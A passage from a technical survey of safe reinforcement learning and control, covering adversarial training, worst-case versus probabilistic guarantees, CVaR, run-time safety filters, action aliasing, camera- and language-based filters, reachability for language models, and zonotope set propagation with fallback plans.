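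The test system was a small simulated car on a road with five obstacles. Its state has five variables, few enough for a grid solver to compute the right answer. The grid held 91 million values, over 1,000 times the number of parameters in the networks. Hsu and colleagues report that the critic had a false-safe rate of 1.4% and wrongly rejected 20.4% of safe states. The controller failed from 10.4% of the states where the optimal controller stays safe against the worst disturbance.

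The learned adversary also missed some failures, as the controller survived against it in 12% of the states where the controller fails in the true worst case. Simulating the two networks against each other therefore doesn't prove that a state is safe. Still, training against an adversary worked much better than training with random disturbances. As the disturbances grew, controllers trained with random disturbances or none quickly became unsafe, while the one trained against the strongest adversary came close to the optimal controller.

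Hsu and colleagues then used the networks to override a separate task controller, starting from 395 states from which the learned safety controller could stay safe. Relying on the sign of the critic kept 94% of runs safe, simulating each plan against the learned adversary kept 99% safe, and checking the forward reachable set for all allowed disturbances kept every run safe. The learned controller is therefore useful even though neither its critic nor its adversary is fully reliable. *MAGICS* (2024) proves that a related training scheme converges locally to an equilibrium of the game.

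### Comparing the two kinds of promise

Ganai and colleagues warn in their 2024 survey that planning for the worst disturbance can be excessively conservative. In the double integrator, for example, a mass moving at a speed of 2 needs a distance of 4 to stop without disturbances and 8 if a constant push of 0.25 opposes the braking. If the push instead changes every 0.1 seconds and is equally likely to take any value between $-0.25$ and $0.25$, the pushes mostly cancel, and the stopping distance is about 4, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. A gap of 5 is then almost always enough, but it is unsafe in the game because the worst-case push requires 8.

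Using probabilities avoids this waste, but the results depend heavily on the noise model. Suppose a system fails whenever Gaussian noise exceeds four times the standard deviation its designer assumes. If the assumed value is correct, the system fails in about 6% of 1,000-step runs. If the true standard deviation is 25% larger, it fails in about 75%. A calculation that treats each step as independent is also invalid when noise persists from step to step, as with a steady wind.

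The two approaches can work together. If a controller is safe against every disturbance within a bound, the probability of failure is at most the probability that the noise ever exceeds that bound. For one-dimensional Gaussian noise over 1,000 steps, the noise exceeds three standard deviations in 93% of runs, so a bound set there is nearly useless. A bound of five standard deviations reduces this to 0.06%, but the controller must then withstand larger disturbances, so its safe set is smaller.

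The worst-case formulation seems preferable when a designer can justify a bound on the disturbance on physical grounds, as with the error of a well-tested model. When large disturbances are possible but rare, some probability of failure is unavoidable, and calculating that probability is better than choosing a bound that excludes those disturbances.

### Between a known distribution and the worst case

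A designer who knows the noise only roughly can let an opponent choose its distribution from a set $\mathcal P$ of plausible ones:

$$p_k(s)=\max\big\{\mathbf 1\{h(s)>0\},\;\min_a\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\mathbb{E}_{P}[\,p_{k+1}(s')\,]\big\}$$

With a single distribution in $\mathcal P$, this is the recursion of Abate and colleagues. If $\mathcal P$ contains every distribution over the bounded disturbances, the opponent can always pick the worst disturbance, and the equation describes the game. *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (2025) solves such problems by dynamic programming, replacing the search over distributions at each step with an easier dual problem. The earlier *A stochastic games framework for verification and control* includes both random noise and an adversary, and maximizes the probability of reaching a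 target safely against the worst-case adversary.

Even a small set $\mathcal P$ can weaken the guarantee a lot over a long run. If a system has a 0.01% probability of failure per step and the opponent can add 0.1 percentage points at each step, the guaranteed upper bound on the probability of failure over 1,000 steps rises from 9.5% to 67%.

Risk-based methods keep one distribution but give more weight to its bad outcomes. The usual measure is *conditional value-at-risk*, or CVaR. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses CVaR to limit cost during training and describes it as the expected cost in the worst fraction $1-\alpha$ of episodes. The erratic agent from the Safety Gym example has one disastrous episode in a hundred. It meets an average budget of 25, but its CVaR at $\alpha=0.99$ is 1,000, so it breaks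 a CVaR limit of 25. The agent with 25 unsafe steps in every episode still meets that limit.

CVaR works better for state-wise safety when it is applied to the worst $h$ of each episode. If the average of this value over the worst 1% of episodes is at or below 0, at most 1% of episodes can contain a failure. Unlike a limit on the probability of failure, this condition also accounts for how bad the failures are. *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions* (2025) cites earlier work by Chapman and colleagues that uses CVaR for safety analysis.

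CVaR is harder to learn than a probability because it depends on whole trajectories and has no Bellman equation in the original state. The standard remedy is to add a continuous variable to the state. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) notes that this usually leads to sparse rewards and false solutions of the new Bellman equation. The paper's reformulation gives a reward at every step and a contractive update, but it still needs the extra variable, which its algorithms divide into a grid.

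A risk measure can also replace the average in a condition that covers only the next step, as in *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (2025). This makes the controller more cautious where the model is most uncertain. The guaranteed probability of safety still decays exponentially as the run gets longer.

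## Overriding unsafe actions at run time

A policy trained for both reward and safety must be retrained, and its safety rechecked, whenever the task changes. A *safety filter* handles safety separately. It sits between the policy and the system, checks each proposed action, and replaces any that would take the system out of the feasible set. The task policy can be a neural network, a conventional planner or a person with a joystick, and it doesn't need to account for the constraint.

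### The switching rule

The simplest filter has two parts, a safety critic $Q_h(s,a)$ and a *safe policy* $\pi_{\text{safe}}$, which only tries to keep the worst future $h$ low. If the task policy proposes $a_{\text{task}}$, the system executes

$$a=\begin{cases}a_{\text{task}}&\text{if } Q_h(s,a_{\text{task}})\le-\varepsilon\\ \pi_{\text{safe}}(s)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\varepsilon\ge 0$ is a margin for errors in the critic. This critic predicts the worst $h$ if the system takes the proposed action now and follows the *safe* policy afterwards. In RCRL, the critic instead evaluates the same policy that pursues the reward.

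Because of this difference, any policy can serve as the task policy. Suppose the critic is exact, the safe policy is the best possible, the dynamics are deterministic and the current state is feasible. If the task policy's action passes the test, the safe policy can still avoid failure from the next state. Otherwise, the safe policy acts, and its action also leads to a feasible state. The same argument applies at every later step.

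Suppose the car that brakes at up to 8 m/s² is travelling at 20 m/s, acts every 0.1 seconds and has a task policy that never brakes. It needs 25 metres to stop. At 28 metres from the wall, another step at full speed would leave 26 metres, so the filter does nothing. At 26 metres, another step would leave only 24, so the filter brakes as hard as it can and the car stops just short of the wall. Engineers call such a filter *least restrictive* because it leaves the policy alone until the last safe moment. The drawback is that the car makes an emergency stop where a better driver would have slowed down gently.

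### Switching, sampling, projecting and masking

A filter can use alternatives to handing control to a safe policy. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts them by how they change the action. They differ, for example, when the double integrator is at rest at its right-hand limit and the task policy pushes right at 0.5. Only actions from $-0.5$ to 0 are safe in that state.

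- *Replacement* executes a safe action that need not resemble the proposal. It can come from a safe policy, as in the switching rule, which might push left at 0.5. It can also be a random draw from the safe actions.
- *Projection* executes the safe action closest to the proposal, here 0:

$$\tilde a=\arg\min_{\hat a}\ \lVert \hat a-a_{\text{task}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat a \text{ being safe in } s$$

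- *Masking* prevents the policy from choosing an unsafe action in the first place. With a short list of actions, the mask deletes the unsafe ones and scales up the probabilities of the rest. With a continuous range, it can squeeze the whole range into the safe part. If actions run from $-0.5$ to $0.5$ and those from $-0.2$ to $0.2$ are safe, a choice of 0.5 becomes 0.2. A choice of 0.2, which was already safe, becomes 0.08.

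Krasowski and colleagues compared random replacement, projection and masking on a pendulum and on a simulated quadrotor with six state variables. They tested five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. All three methods used the same precomputed safe set, which allows for every disturbance within a bound. No filtered agent violated the constraint, even early in training, while the unfiltered agents still violated it after training had converged.

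On the quadrotor, replacement earned the most reward on average and intervened far less often than projection. Projection puts the action on the edge of the safe range, which often leads to a state with even fewer safe actions. Small rounding errors can then leave the optimizer without a solution, so a projection filter needs a fallback. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the designer already has a suitable barrier function or predictive controller.

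In both tasks, the agent holds a system steady near the middle of its safe set, where a random safe action does little harm. In a task that runs along the boundary of that set, such as overtaking in a narrow lane, replacing an unsafe action with a random safe one would probably work much worse than correcting it slightly.

### What a separate filter makes possible

The safety argument for a filter depends only on the dynamics, the critic and the safe policy, so an engineer can check the filter once and then change the task policy as often as necessary. A filter also protects the system while the task policy is still learning, which is when most of RCRL's violations occur.

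The constraint can also change independently. In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (2024), a person describes a hazard in words, and a vision-language model (a network that processes images and text together) turns the description and the camera image into a new failure set. The robot then updates its backward reachable set and filter without changing its task policy.

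Overriding unsafe actions requires a reliable safety check. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a hard guarantee needs a model that covers everything the real system might do, and measurements whose errors stay within known bounds. If the check is too cautious, the agent may be left with only trivial options, such as staying parked at the side of the road indefinitely.

### Jitter and lost reward

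A task policy that ignores the constraint will keep choosing actions that would cross the boundary. Rao and colleagues object that a switching filter then produces jittery behaviour, which they consider especially undesirable when a person shares control. At the right-hand limit of the double integrator, the task policy pushes right, the safe policy pushes left, and as soon as a small gap opens, the task policy pushes right again. The command can flip between $+0.5$ and $-0.5$ until the episode ends.

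Projection avoids the flipping in this example, because it executes 0 and the mass stays where it is. But it must solve an optimization problem at each step, and it leaves no margin. Krasowski and colleagues cite an argument by Fisac and others that steering firmly away from danger works better than making the smallest possible correction when the real world differs from the model. As a compromise, Krasowski and colleagues suggest projecting to a point slightly inside the safe range.

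A filter can also prevent an agent from completing its task. Suppose a drone's policy flies straight towards a target behind a pillar. The filter stops the drone in front of the pillar, but the policy keeps outputting the same forward action, and the drone never arrives because neither component plans a detour. Lost reward of this kind may have contributed to the low score of the filter that JointSAC outperformed on the hopping robot.

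### Action aliasing

One remedy is to train the task policy with the filter switched on, so that it learns what the filter will do, but the agent then can't distinguish between some unsafe actions. At the right-hand limit, a projection filter turns proposals of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 into the same action, 0. All three lead to the same next state and reward, so the agent can't learn that 0.1 was closer to being safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing*.

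They prove that it happens whenever the set of safe actions is convex. All unsafe proposals that lie in a direction perpendicular to the boundary at some point project to that point. An exact critic therefore assigns them the same value:

$$Q(s,a_{\text{unsafe}})=Q(s,\tilde a)$$

The critic is flat in this direction, so an actor that follows the critic's gradient gets no signal to return to the safe range. The system remains safe, since the filter corrects every proposal. But if the best action lies well inside the safe range, the agent may never find it, because the filter moves all its proposals to the edge, even with some random variation.

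The filter's effect on training depends on where the designer puts it. If the filter is part of the environment, the critic takes the proposed action as input and has to learn the filter's effect from data. If it is the last layer of the policy network, the critic receives only executed actions, and the policy's gradient passes through the projection. When the proposed action is unsafe, the projection removes the component of the gradient perpendicular to the safe set's boundary. For example, if two-dimensional actions are safe when $a_1\le 0$, a proposal of $(0.5,\,0.3)$ becomes $(0,\,0.3)$. Changing the first number slightly doesn't change the result, so training can correct only the second.

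Markgraf and colleagues prove that both designs have the same best achievable value. For algorithms with random policies and a critic that depends only on the state, the individual training updates are also identical. The designs differ for deterministic policies. With the filter outside the policy, the critic's slope can lead the actor back towards the safe range, because a trained critic is never perfectly flat. With the filter inside the policy, the gradient passes through a projection and is exactly zero in the perpendicular direction. In theory, aliasing should therefore do more damage when the filter is inside the policy.

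### Penalizing interventions

The usual remedy for aliasing is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes:

$$r'=r-w\,\lVert a_{\text{task}}-\tilde a\rVert^2$$

Proposals of 0.1 and 0.5 now receive different rewards, so the critic's value estimate rises towards the safe range. If the filter is inside the policy, changing the reward can't restore the missing gradient, so designers add the squared distance directly to the policy's training loss. Markgraf and colleagues propose training a second critic to predict all future penalties, which can also move the policy into the interior of the safe range.

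They tested these options with TD3, an actor-critic algorithm with a deterministic policy, on four tasks with seven training runs each. The table gives the mean return, where higher is better. For the three modified methods, it shows the result with the best of four penalty weights.

| Task | Filter in environment | With penalty | Filter in policy | With distance loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
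| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without modifications, the filter in the policy did clearly worse in the three harder tasks, as the theory predicts. Both modifications closed most of this gap or reversed it. Choosing the best weight favours the modified methods. The standard deviations range from about 5 to 23, so the smaller differences mean little. Putting the filter in the policy also made training 3.6 to 12.5 times slower.

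Penalties make the agent rely less on the filter but sometimes worsen its performance on the task. On the quadrotor, a penalty cut interventions per episode from 194 to 46 and improved the return. In the building task, where the agent controls a battery and a heat pump, a weight of 1 eliminated interventions but lowered the return from −16.1 to −23.1. On the pendulum, the largest weight lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5. The right weight depends on the task, which is the same difficulty that led researchers from penalties to constrained methods. Here, however, the filter still keeps the system safe when a badly chosen weight lowers the return.

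Krasowski and colleagues also found that penalties helped. With a constant penalty per intervention, the filtered quadrotor agents received more reward on average than the unfiltered ones. They also tried training the agent on the executed action as if the agent had chosen it. This suits algorithms that learn from stored experience but not PPO, which is designed for data from its current policy. On the pendulum with discrete actions and projection, PPO agents trained this way still needed corrections on 28% of steps after training. Agents trained on their own proposed actions needed corrections on 3% of steps, and those that also received a penalty needed none.

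Rao and colleagues cite aliasing as a reason to avoid external projections. These results support the weaker conclusion that anyone who trains with a filter should try penalizing interventions. Doing so sacrifices some modularity, because a policy trained to suit one filter may need retraining when the constraint changes.

### Filters that work from camera images

The filters described so far need a state such as position and speed. A robot with a camera receives pixels, and nobody can write down $h$ or the dynamics for pixels. An early way around this was a 2021 car-racing method by Bingqing Chen and colleagues, which Ganai and colleagues include in their survey. It compressed a camera image of 192 by 144 pixels and the car's speed into 40 numbers, which the actors and critics, including the safety critic, used as the state. Earlier reachability work in the survey's table used states with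 at most 18 dimensions.

*Latent safety filters* develop this idea. An encoder network turns each observation into a list of numbers $z$, the *latent state*, and a learned *world model* predicts how $z$ changes with each action. The safety value follows the same equation as before, with $z$ in place of $s$.

A trained classifier can supply the sign of $h(z)$, so failures need not be defined by distance and could include spilling a drink or toppling a stack. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) is an early example. Its filter has the usual two parts, a safety monitor and a policy that avoids failure where possible.

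Two systems from 2026 use the encoder of a large pretrained robot model and learn the safety value from steps in a simulator rather than from a world model's predictions. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) ask whether one filter can work for several robots. The same hand movement may be safe for one arm but make another arm's elbow hit something. Their latent state therefore has a separate entry for each link of the robot, with the link's position and velocity and the nearby parts of the scene. The safe policy outputs a change for each joint, so it can control arms with different numbers of joints.

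The experiments used five two-armed robots on five tasks, such as stacking bowls, with an obstacle in the way that the task planner did not account for. Each filter was trained on four of the robots and then also controlled the fifth.

| | Episodes with a collision | Tasks completed | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64.1% | 32.2% | none |
| CrossSafe, robots from training | 39.8% | 23.7% | 13.2% |
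| CrossSafe, new robot | 49.8% | 29.4% | 9.2% |

The filter, trained only on arms with six joints, transferred unevenly to new robots. The collision rate fell from 66.0% to 60.4% on a robot with seven joints per arm, but rose from 51.6% to 56.0% on another. The benefit of the more elaborate latent state is also unclear. On the training robots, a version without the added velocities and spatial attention had a 38.3% collision rate and completed 31.3% of tasks, both slightly better than the full version. On new robots, it had a 51.5% collision rate but completed 35.0% of tasks.

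The filter's discount factor and speed may limit what it can do. The discount factor was 0.9, and in the earlier example where a crash is certain, a critic with this discount misses any crash at least 7 steps away, which is 0.28 seconds at 25 steps per second. An arm that can stop almost at once may not need more warning, but one that has to move around an obstacle probably does. Each decision also took 73 milliseconds on the graphics card used for the tests, while a step lasts 40. A simulator can pause until the decision is ready, but the filter is too slow on that card to control a real robot at this rate.

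The second system accepts constraints in plain language. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) gives the encoder a sentence such as "avoid the milk box" along with the camera images, so the same scene can have different safety values under different instructions. When the critic rejects an action, the filter samples several candidates from the safe policy and several small variations of the proposed action. It then executes the candidate closest to the proposed action among those the critic rates as safe. This approximate projection worked better overall than executing the safe policy's first suggestion.

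In one task, a robot arm had to move a block without touching certain objects. Across 50 test scenes, the camera-based filter reduced the share with collisions from 76% to 46%, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. A version of the filter that received the exact positions of all objects had the same collision rate but succeeded in 60% of scenes, so poor perception explains part of the lost success and apparently none of the remaining collisions. In a wiping task, the camera-based filter reduced collisions only from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt wiped away fell from 62% to 6%.

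The filter responded to the constraint's wording. When the task controller steered the arm towards an object named in the constraint, the arm touched it in 26% of runs, compared with 74% for an object the constraint didn't mention. For objects the filter hadn't seen in training, the difference was much smaller, at 52% and 60%.

For training, $h$ still came from distances in the simulator. Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether a vision-language model could provide $h$ by judging images. The most accurate of eleven models recognized 95% of the safe scenes but only 56% of the failures. A filter trained on such labels would learn to treat many failures as allowed.

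### Reachability for language models

A language model also produces its output step by step, and an early choice of words can lead to a harmful answer much later. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) treats text generation as a dynamical system whose state is the model's hidden state, the internal numbers the model uses to compute the next piece of text. The method, BRT-Align, uses a backward reachable set of hidden states to predict unsafe continuations before the unsafe text appears. It can then stop the generation, call in a person, or steer the model towards a safe continuation. It steers only near the unsafe region, so harmless answers remain unchanged.

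The analogy with a car is imperfect because a language model can nearly always stop or refuse, so almost any unfinished text can still be completed safely. The safety value of the model's usual way of continuing, $V_h^{\pi}$, is a more useful quantity.

Stopping is less useful for agents that act through software. An agent that halts halfway through moving a company's files may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished or undone the job. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) criticizes existing guardrails for only blocking inputs and outputs. It uses reinforcement learning on the outcomes of several steps to train a filter to detect danger and take corrective action. The filter can work with any underlying language model, just as a robot's filter works with any task policy.

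Text has no physical measure of safety like the distance to a wall in metres. A person or a classifier has to judge which outcomes count as failures, and any error in that judgement carries over into the filter.

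## Reachable sets with guaranteed bounds

A learned safety value can be wrong by an unknown amount, and the error carries over to any filter that relies on it. *Set propagation* avoids this by computing a region, called an *enclosure*, that is certain to contain every state the system could reach under a given plan. If the enclosure stays clear of all obstacles, so does the system, whatever values the uncertain quantities take. Of the three checks in the ISAACS tests, only the one that used set propagation kept every run safe. The enclosure is usually larger than the true forward reachable set, so the method is conservative.

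### Boxes and zonotopes

The simplest enclosure is an *interval* for each state variable, which gives a box in the state space. Boxes take little computation, but they can't represent dependence between variables. Suppose the true set is a square and the dynamics rotate it by 45 degrees at each step. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is 41% wider than the original square. The next step rotates this box instead of the square, so the width grows by the same factor. After eight steps, the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. Engineers call this growth the *wrapping effect*.

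A *zonotope* doesn't have this problem under linear dynamics. It consists of a centre $c$ and a list of vectors $g_1,\dots,g_p$, its *generators*:

$$Z=\Big\{\,c+\sum_{i=1}^{p}\beta_i\,g_i\;:\;-1\le\beta_i\le 1\Big\}$$

A box is a zonotope with one generator per axis. Further generators add pairs of parallel sides, so a zonotope in the plane can be a hexagon or an octagon. A zonotope's half-width along an axis is the sum of the absolute values of its generators' entries for that axis. A linear map $M$ turns the centre $c$ into $Mc$ and each generator $g_i$ into $Mg_i$, with no loss of accuracy. To add an independent source of uncertainty, such as wind, the algorithm adds the two centres and joins the two lists of generators. The list grows at every step, so most algorithms occasionally merge generators to limit its length, which enlarges the set slightly.

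### One step through a linearized model

Most robots have nonlinear dynamics, $s'=f(s,a)+w$, where the noise $w$ lies in a known zonotope $W$. The standard approach, which *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019) summarizes, is to linearize $f$ and treat the linearization error as one more uncertain input. For a fixed action $a$, one step from the enclosure $R_t$ is

$$R_{t+1}=f(s^*,a)+A\,(R_t-s^*)\;\oplus\;\mathcal L\;\oplus\;W$$

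Here $s^*$ is the centre of $R_t$, $A$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$ at $s^*$, and $\oplus$ adds every element of one set to every element of the other. The set $\mathcal L$ must contain every possible linearization error. By Taylor's theorem, the error in the $i$-th state variable is $\tfrac12(s-s^*)^{\top}J_i\,(s-s^*)$, where $J_i$ holds the second derivatives of $f_i$ at some unknown point between $s^*$ and $s$. *Nonlinear Reachable Set Computation and Model Predictive Control for Safe Hypersonic Re-entry* (2024) bounds it by the largest value it could take:

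$$|\mathcal L_i|\;\le\;\tfrac12\,\gamma^{\top}\max|J_i|\;\gamma$$

where $\gamma$ lists the half-widths of $R_t$. *Robust Model Predictive Control for nonlinear discrete-time systems* (2024) finds the maximum with interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper bound through each calculation instead of a single number.

Take a car that drives at exactly 20 m/s and so moves 2 metres per 0.1-second step in the direction of its heading $\theta$. Its position changes to $x+2\cos\theta$ and $y+2\sin\theta$. Suppose the sensors place it at $x=y=0$, give or take 0.1 metres on each axis, with a heading of 0, give or take 0.1 radians. The linearized model is $x'=x+2$ and $y'=y+2\theta$, and one step changes the zonotope as follows:

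| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Centre $(x,y,\theta)$ | (0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Position generators | (0.1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0) | (0.1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0) |
| Heading generator | (0, 0, 0.1) | (0, 0.2, 0.1) |
| Error generators | none | (0.01, 0, 0) and (0, 0.001, 0) |

The new heading generator preserves the link between drifting left and pointing left, which would be lost in a box. The error bound of 0.01 metres comes from the second derivative of $2\cos\theta$, whose magnitude is at most 2, so the bound is $\tfrac12\cdot 2\cdot 0.1^2$. The car actually moves between 1.99 and 2.00 metres forward, while the enclosure allows 1.99 to 2.01. Doubling the heading uncertainty to 0.2 radians would raise the bound to 0.04 metres, because the bound grows with the square of the set's width. The hypersonic re-entry method splits a set when its linearization error exceeds a chosen tolerance,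 which keeps the result accurate but leaves more sets to propagate.

### Why the margin grows with the horizon

Now let the car approach a wall at a speed between 19.9 and 20.1 m/s, with its position uncertain by 0.1 metres and its full braking anywhere between 7.5 and 8.5 m/s². The farthest point at which it could stop is

$$0.1+\frac{20.1^2}{2\cdot 7.5}\approx 27.0\text{ metres}$$

compared with 25 metres for the exact values of 20 m/s and 8 m/s². The uncertain brakes account for about 1.7 of the extra 2 metres. At a gap of 26 metres, the car could probably stop, but no method that respects these bounds can promise it.

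While the car brakes, its position after $t$ seconds is uncertain by $0.1+0.1t+0.25t^2$ metres. This is 0.11 metres after a tenth of a second, 0.45 after one second and 1.3 after two. The uncertainty grows because the small error in speed acts for longer and the error in braking also changes the speed. Even an exact calculation would have to include this uncertainty. In a nonlinear system, the linearization error adds to it. Because that error grows with the square of the set's width, each step starts from a larger set and adds a larger error. Over a long enough horizon, the enclosure becomes so wide that it touches an obstacle under any plan.

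Feedback slows this growth. If the plan includes a controller that corrects deviations, the possible trajectories stay closer together, and the enclosure can be computed with those future corrections included.

### A fallback plan for all time

Checking only a short horizon avoids wide enclosures but proves little by itself. Suppose the car is 22 metres from the wall and brakes fully. It covers about 16 metres in the first second, so a one-second check finds no collision, but it needs at least 23 metres to stop and will hit the wall.

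The solution is to accept only plans that end in a state where the system can stay safe indefinitely, such as a standstill. Selim, Alanwar and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis*, use this rule for robots that can brake to a stop. At each step, the safety layer does the following:

1. Take the actions that the policy proposes and append the braking manoeuvre.
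2. Compute the enclosure of the whole plan, up to and including the stop.
3. If it overlaps an obstacle, try to adjust the plan.
4. If a safe plan results, execute its first action. Otherwise, continue with the previous plan.

The proof is by induction. The robot starts at rest in a safe state, so it has a safe plan, which is to stay there. If it has a safe plan at one step, then at the next step it either has a new one or can finish the old one, which ends with the robot stopped. The robot is therefore safe for all time, even though the horizon only has to cover a few actions and the stop.

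With guaranteed bounds, the car brakes earlier than it did with exact values. Suppose its policy never brakes and the layer decides every 0.1 seconds. At 30 metres from the wall, the worst-case distance for one more step at full speed followed by braking is $0.1+2.0+26.9=29.0$ metres, so the layer allows the step. At 28 metres, the same plan fails the check and the car brakes. The switching filter, which used exact values, waited until 26 metres.

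A standstill isn't safe everywhere, for instance in the fast lane of a motorway. The layer in Wang and Althoff's driving framework therefore pairs each intended trajectory with a fail-safe one and uses an *invariably safe set*, in which the car can remain safe from then on. Selim and colleagues note that an aircraft, which can't stop, can fly in circles. A designer doesn't need a plan if they already have a set that some action can always keep the system inside. Markgraf and colleagues describe how to check that the zonotope of all possible next states lies inside such a set. The check requires only one step of propagation, but finding the set beforehand is still hard in high dimensions.

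### Computing the sets in advance

*Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) mostly avoids propagating sets through a drone's full dynamics at every decision, which would take too long. The policy chooses the parameters of a short trajectory, such as its peak velocity, and a conventional controller issues the motor commands to follow it. The method describes these trajectories with a simple model and computes their zonotopes offline for the whole range of parameters. Every trajectory ends in braking, which serves as its fallback.

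During operation, the method looks up the sets for the proposed parameters, widens them by the tracking error (how far the real robot may stray from the trajectory), and compares them with the obstacles. If the proposal is unsafe, the method tries random alternatives. Planning took 0.027 seconds for a pole balanced on a cart, 0.058 seconds for a car and 0.22 seconds for a drone with 12 state variables.

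The weak point is the tracking error, which Shao and colleagues estimated from sampled extreme cases instead of deriving a formal bound. The proof therefore holds only if the samples capture the largest error. In later tests by Selim and colleagues, the method had no collisions on three robots but collided in 2% of runs on a hexarotor (a drone with six rotors) in wind. A valid guarantee would rule out any collision, so one of its assumptions must have failed. The most likely explanation seems to be that the tracking error exceeded the margin.

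### Enclosures from recorded data

Selim and colleagues do without a model. They drive the robot around an empty environment with random commands for 500 time steps and use the recordings to build enclosures, following the approach of *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Zonotopes* (2020). Each propagation step fits a linear model to the data by least squares, centred on the current state and action. It then widens the result by three amounts:

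- the noise zonotope $W$;
- the range of the fitted model's errors on the recorded steps, after allowing for noise;
- $L\delta/2$ for each state variable, where $L$ limits how fast the dynamics can change between nearby states and $\delta$ limits the gaps between data points.

To test for a collision, the method solves a small linear program whose optimal value exceeds 1 exactly when the enclosure and the obstacle don't overlap. If they overlap, the gradient of this value shows how to change the actions to move the enclosure away from the obstacle. Using the gradient is faster than trying random alternatives when the plan has many separate actions.

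In simulations of four robots, agents using the layer never collided, while unprotected agents collided in 11% to 63% of runs. With the layer, the quadrotor reached its goal in 76% of episodes, up from 54% without it, mainly because it no longer crashed. The new layer took 60 milliseconds per decision for the quadrotor, compared with 261 milliseconds for the method of Shao and colleagues on the same computer.

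The proof has two gaps in practice. First, Selim and colleagues estimate the constant $L$ from the recordings. Five hundred points spread evenly over five dimensions come to fewer than four per axis, so the dynamics could change more steeply between points than the estimate allows. They say this much data was enough in their tests and leave a formal analysis to future work. Second, the proof covers only the sampled moments, ten per second, and the quadrotor flies 0.79 metres between samples at its top speed of 7.9 m/s.

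### One enclosure for all actions

When an action fails the check, these two methods have to search for another one. Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, instead compute a single enclosure for all actions and track which part belongs to which action.

The braking car shows the idea. Let the command be $a=4+4\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between $-1$ and 1, so that it covers everything from no braking to 8 m/s². From 20 m/s, the car's position after one second is

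$$18-2\alpha\;\pm\;0.45$$

where 0.45 metres is the uncertainty calculated above. If an obstacle stands 17 metres ahead, the car is clear of it at that moment only if $18-2\alpha+0.45\le 17$, or $\alpha\ge 0.725$. If the policy proposes 4 m/s², the closest safe command is therefore 6.9. The algorithm finds it without computing a second enclosure.

For nonlinear systems, Kochdumper and colleagues use *polynomial zonotopes*, in which the factors can also appear as powers and products:

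$$\Big\{\,c+\sum_i\Big(\prod_k\alpha_k^{E_{ki}}\Big)g_i+\sum_j\beta_j\,q_j\;:\;-1\le\alpha_k,\beta_j\le 1\Big\}$$

The whole numbers $E_{ki}$ are the exponents. The agent chooses the factors $\alpha_k$ through its action, while the $\beta_j$ stand for noise and approximation errors. An action is safe only if the set avoids every obstacle for all values of the $\beta_j$. A term such as $\alpha_1\alpha_2$ can describe how speed and steering act together, which gives the set a curved shape that an ordinary zonotope can't represent. But the optimization problem is harder, partly because the car may have to choose whether to pass an obstacle on the left or right. A simplified version encloses the curved set in an ordinary zonotope, which makes the problem faster to solve but rules out some safe actions.

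The tests included a physical model racing car that drove at up to 0.5 m/s with all computation on board. The car hit an obstacle when its policy ran without the shield and reached the goal when the shield was added. In 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, the shield reduced collisions from 10 to none, and the share in which the car reached its goal rose from 95.4% to 96.3%.

The basic shield guarantees safety only up to its horizon, and Kochdumper and colleagues say that extending the guarantee requires a fail-safe planner or a final stop. In the traffic tests the horizon was 0.8 seconds, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 16 metres, less than its stopping distance. The proof therefore didn't guarantee that the tests would be free of collisions, but the fact that they were is good evidence that the shield works.

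More exact sets also mattered less than one might expect. In a simulated tunnel, the shield and the earlier method of Shao and colleagues each intervened on 5,078 of 5,760 steps, with average corrections of 1.13 m/s and 1.22 m/s, respectively.

### A learned route to a certified set

Braking is a simple fallback, but many systems have no braking manoeuvre, or only a poor one. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, learn the fallback and still prove safety. Their method, PS2-RL, starts from a small *base set* around an equilibrium, such as a drone hovering, and a standard linear controller provably keeps the system inside this set. Outside the set, a learned policy tries to bring the system into it without a failure on the way.

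Training uses a *safe-arrival value*. For some $\beta$ just below 1, this value is $\beta^{N}$ if the policy safely reaches the base set after $N$ steps, and 0 if it fails or never arrives. Maximizing it favours safe arrival over failure and fast arrival over slow. Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can learn this value because it obeys the usual type of Bellman equation.

Together, the learned policy and the base controller form a *backup policy*. Let $s_t$ be the state after following it for $t$ seconds, and let $h_B$ be at or below 0 inside the base set. The certified states are those with

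$$\max\Big\{\max_{0\le t\le T}h(s_t),\;\;h_B(s_T)\Big\}\le 0$$

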